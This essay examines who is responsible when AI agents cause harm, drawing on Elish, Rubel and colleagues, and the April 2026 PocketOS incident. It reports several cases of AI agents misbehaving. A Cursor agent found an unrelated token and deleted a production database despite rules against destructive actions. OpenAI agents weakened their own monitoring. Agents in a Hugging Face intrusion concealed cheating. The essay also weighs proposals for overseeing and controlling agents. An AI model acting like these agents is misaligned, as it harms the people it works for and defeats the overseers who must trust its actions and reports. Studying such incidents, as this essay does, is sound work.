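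A company that uses the autonomous-AI defence claims to be in a responsibility gap. It describes the system as a tool and part of its own service while everything works, then as an agent that acted by itself once harm occurs. Matthias meant his argument to cover legal liability as well as blame, but it is weaker in law because legislators can make a company pay without deciding that it deserves blame, and the European Union's product rules do this.

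In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents that people blamed on someone, usually the person nearest the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators had indeed switched off backup pumps that the reactor needed. But no instrument showed them the cooling water level directly, and they had to infer it from a tank that gave a misleading indication. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with a clogged pipe.

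Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Its software failed to recognise her, and Uber's self-driving mode disabled the emergency braking that came with the car. Within days, the local police chief nevertheless suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver, who had been looking down, might face charges.

Elish considers this more than scapegoating because a system's design can produce it without anyone planning to shift the blame. Regulators treat an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking control in an emergency, but if the autopilot gives the required time and the handover still goes wrong, this standard treats the failure as the pilot's.

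A seller can create a moral crumple zone by describing its system as an agent in advertisements and as a tool after an accident. Buyers become less attentive because they believe the machine is in charge, and the seller then blames them for their inattention. Tesla's defence in the Benavides case resembles this. The driver, George McGee, is an imperfect example because he could have looked at the road, so he had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island.

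Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned the fault to the manufacturer.

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019) imagine a university department head who wants to abolish a subject. She has the power to do it herself but would rather avoid a row, so she appoints a committee of people who she knows want the same thing. She gets the result she wanted, and when colleagues complain, she tells them that the committee decided.

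Software can take the committee's place. Suppose a hospital manager wants to reduce home visits and buys a scheduling program that she knows will cut them. She launders her agency, on the definition that Rubel and colleagues give, if five things are true:

1. She is morally responsible for deciding who gets visits.
2. She makes sure the program has some part in causing the result.
3. She presents the program as having qualities that matter morally, such as neutrality or reliability.
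4. By doing so, she obscures how much of the result she caused.
5. As a result, she fails to account properly for the decision to the patients who lose their visits.

Using the program is not in itself wrong. If the manager told patients that she had chosen it to cut visits, and explained why, she would not meet the last two conditions. Laundering involves describing the program to patients as an agent that assessed their needs, while the manager and her staff describe it among themselves as a tool for carrying out a decision she has already made.

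"The system decided" could therefore describe a real gap in responsibility, or a decision the manager made herself and attributed to the program. To tell which, an investigator would need to know what she expected the program to do when she bought it.

### The choice to grant access

Matthias thought society had to choose between giving up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, and living with the responsibility gap. But people who use such machines also choose what the machines can affect. The office tower's owner could not have predicted which caller the lift would leave waiting, but could have asked for a rule requiring it to answer every call within five minutes. An owner who decided against such a rule had some control over the half-hour wait.

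Matthias comes close to this reply in a footnote, where he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats that as a separate point. For AI agents it is often the main point, because an agent can delete files or spend money only through an account, password or program, which a person has usually supplied. The gap then results partly from a decision by whoever gave the agent more access than its task required.

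The reply is weaker when the access was reasonable. Matthias also discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it unlikely to miss a cancer, though this meant more false alarms. A clinic that uses it has accepted that some healthy patients will get a frightening result, and perhaps nobody deserves blame when one does. But the clinic can still explain why it accepted the risk, which is what Rubel and colleagues think responsibility mainly requires.

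The reply also does not cover every agent that gets out of control. Sometimes a person grants access without knowing how much, and sometimes an agent obtains access that nobody meant it to have, as OpenAI's agent did before the Hugging Face intrusion. Somebody still chose the agent's surroundings in these cases, but choosing them carelessly is a lesser wrong than causing the damage deliberately.

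### Two errors in oversight

The way staff describe an agent can also affect what they check while it is working and what they repair after it fails.

If people think only about what an AI agent did, they may not ask who gave it the password it used, which check was missing, or what its training had rewarded. They are likely to respond by writing a sterner instruction or by switching to a newer model and giving it the same password.

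People who think of an AI agent only as a tool are likely to check whether it did what they asked. A team might approve a coding agent's work because the finished program runs, without checking what else the agent changed to get it running. If a file later turns out to be missing, the team may look for an employee who deleted it or for a disk fault. If the incident form has only the categories "user error" and "malfunction", the team can't record that the software completed its task in a way nobody requested, so the next team never hears about it.

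Even a developer's own tests can miss such behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model it had trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access after staff saw kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured. The company wrote new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, and admitted that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

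OpenAI disclosed unrequested behaviour, so its staff were evidently looking for it. A business that treats the same models as ordinary office software may have no one checking for such behaviour.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. PocketOS kept the database with a hosting company, Railway. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

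Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published an account of the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab published Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system where programmers test changes. It found that some login details did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. To do so, it searched for a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single command, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

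| Question | What the accounts say | What is disputed or missing |
|---|---|---|
| What had people instructed? | A routine task in staging, under project rules against destructive actions | Crane has not published the prompt |
| What access did the agent have? | A token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains, but which could also delete the company's data | Whether PocketOS could have chosen a more limited token |
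| Which step did nobody request? | Deleting the volume | The claim depends on Crane's account and on what the agent wrote afterwards |
| Who could have stopped it? | PocketOS, Cursor and Railway, each at a different point | Whether anyone at PocketOS had to approve the agent's commands |
| What do the logs show? | The deletion command, sent with a valid token | Nobody has published the full record of the session |

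#### Instructions and access

The rule that the agent later quoted prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a volume is not a git command, so the agent violated the rule's purpose but arguably not its wording. Crane's conclusion does not depend on this detail, because he argues that written instructions are only advice to a model and that the token system and the hosting company's servers should enforce the limits.

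Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower ones, including tokens for a single project that can be limited to one environment. Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab does not list a simple token that could only change domains, which is what Crane needed, but a token limited to staging would probably have protected the live data. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

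#### Opportunities to prevent it

The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a person watching the agent to notice and stop it. PocketOS could have kept the token off the machine where the agent was working, or kept a recent backup with another company. Cursor could have required a person's approval before the agent sent the command. In documentation that Crane quotes, Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop actions affecting live systems.

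Railway could have delayed the deletion. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to cancel, but a deletion command from software took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to those commands. It also recovered the data. Crane had feared that the backups were gone, but Abdelwahab explains that they only appeared to be unavailable.

There was not much of a responsibility gap here. Crane lists earlier reports of Cursor's agents running destructive commands, including one in December 2025 after a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", so Cursor, at least, could have foreseen this kind of harm. Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway. He says much less about the part played by his own company, PocketOS, although he does say it would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving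 AI, lists PocketOS as the deployer.

#### The confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken "every principle" it was given. Crane presents this reply as a confession and as "the agent on the record".

A language model asked about a disaster generates a plausible answer from the conversation so far, so its reply is not a log and may not match whatever produced the earlier command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* sensibly advised skepticism about the details that came from the chatbot. Anything the agent wrote before sending the command would be better evidence, because it could not be an after-the-fact explanation.

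Abdelwahab also states that nobody told the agent to delete a database. Railway's servers would ordinarily have received only the command and the token, so he may be relying on Crane for this claim.

#### Checking both descriptions

News coverage favoured the agent description, as in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also calls the agent "rogue", but reads Railway's post as accepting some of the blame. Abdelwahab uses both descriptions within a few lines, writing that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" and then that a "next word predictor machine" will do what such machines do.

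Each description contains a factual claim that documents could confirm or refute. The agent description implies that the software chose to delete the volume without being asked, which could be checked against the prompt and the session record. If a PocketOS programmer had typed "remove any volume that is causing the mismatch", the agent would have been following an instruction, however unwise. The tool description implies that the software worked within powers that people had given it, which could be checked against Railway's records of the token. If the agent had broken into a password manager to get the token, the tool description would be badly misleading.

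On the published accounts, both claims are largely true. Nobody asked for the deletion, and the token was valid, although PocketOS had not created it for the agent to use. Each fact suggests a different fix. A narrower token or a 48-hour delay would have protected the database from this agent, a careless employee or a thief. But a delay does not make the agent more likely to ask before it deletes something, and customers of other hosting companies may not have that protection. Crane left the model's responsibility for a later article, so he wrote much more about the token than about why the agent looked for one.

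### Proposals that keep people liable

If both descriptions can be true, the law and company policy can treat a machine as something that acts and still hold people responsible for it. Several proposals are meant to do this.

#### The powerful insider

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should guard against AI models as they guard against their own staff. He reasons that anyone capable who has access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, so his argument does not assume that models are malicious. Companies already handle this risk by checking who people are, limiting what they can access and recording what they do. Nadella would apply the same measures to models, with controls outside the model so that it cannot tamper with them. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency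 brake for AI models that may be compromised*, counts seven rules in the essay, including an emergency brake.

This proposal avoids both errors in oversight because a company that follows it records the model's actions as it would an employee's and also reviews who gave the model access. Nadella also writes that "we simply can't outsource" responsibility.

The main objection is that by "we" Nadella means customers. The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) complains that the cost and the liability now fall on buyers, while Microsoft sells the product. Nadella writes that users remain responsible whatever assurances a model provider gives. This is good advice for customers, but it also suits providers. PocketOS could have followed most of his rules and still needed Railway to add the delay. The approach is fair only if sellers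 supply the controls that customers cannot build, and pay when those controls fail.

The comparison with employees also has a limit. Most employees know they may lose their job or go to prison if they abuse their access. A company can't threaten a model with anything comparable, so it has to rely more on restricting access.

#### Operational agency

Mukherjee and Chang propose an approach they call operational agency, in which courts would use evidence about an AI system to judge the people behind it. How persistently the system pursues a goal would stand in for intent, and how well it predicts consequences would stand in for foresight. Courts would also consider the system's safety architecture. They would then map the links between the developer, anyone who adapted the model, the deployer and the user, and divide the responsibility among them.

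They compare this with Roman law, under which nobody could sue a slave. A master who gave a slave a fund to trade with was liable for the slave's deals up to the value of the fund, but for the full amount of any deal he had ordered. The master's liability depended on what he had authorised, and a court could similarly base a company's liability on the permissions it gives an agent.

The argument is weak where it infers a person's intent from the agent's behavior. Cursor's agent pursued its goal persistently enough to search for a token, but that is no evidence that anyone at Cursor or PocketOS wanted the data deleted. It may be evidence that the developers were careless, because they built a persistent agent and did too little to restrain it.

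Mukherjee and Chang describe their framework as both a sword and a shield, so defendants can use it too. A user could argue that the agent's plan went far beyond a harmless request, and a developer could point to its safety features. Those may be good defences, but they become easier to make as agents act more independently, and the responsibility gap returns if every defendant succeeds with one.

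#### Companies that AI systems run

It is hard to trace an act to a person if nobody can tell which AI system did it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because her home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the companies recognises the agent that approved the connection.

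Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. An AI system could act for the A-corp only by presenting a secure digital certificate, so investigators could trace each authorised act to the company and its owners.

They also expect A-corps to behave better than unattached agents. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and an A-corp that pays damages would have less of both. Its AI managers would therefore have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with systems with the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would eventually run out of money.

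The most serious objection is that victims could go uncompensated. An owner could put $5,000 into an A-corp, take out the profits every month and leave an injured person with an empty company to sue. Arbel and colleagues would allow owners to be held liable when they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but that does not help when the agent's behaviour was hard to predict, which is when the A-corp is supposed to be most useful. Compulsory insurance could solve much of this problem, but its cost might discourage people from forming A-corps voluntarily. Agents that hide what they do, or act without the certificate, would still be hard to trace.

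#### Limited personhood

Legislators could instead give an AI system a few legal capacities, such as owning a fund and paying damages from it, without giving it a person's other rights. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2017 resolution in which the European Parliament suggested liability for a class of "electronic persons". They argue for imposing consequences on AI systems as well as owners because, as agents work for longer with less supervision, some will do harm that no human could have prevented by being careful. They add that a penalty that makes an agent's goal harder to reach might deter it, whether or not it is conscious.

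The main objection to making an AI agent a legal person is Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's warning about responsibility laundering. PocketOS's customers would gain nothing from a right to sue Claude if Claude owned nothing. They could recover something if the law made Anthropic or Cursor pay into a fund for such claims, but an insurance policy in the company's name would do the same without creating a new legal person for the company to blame.

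Penalties also may not deter harm. An agent that plans around penalties can reduce them either by doing less harm or by hiding it better, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to conceal their cheating. Penalties could work only if someone detected the harm, and they would give agents another reason to interfere with the logs.
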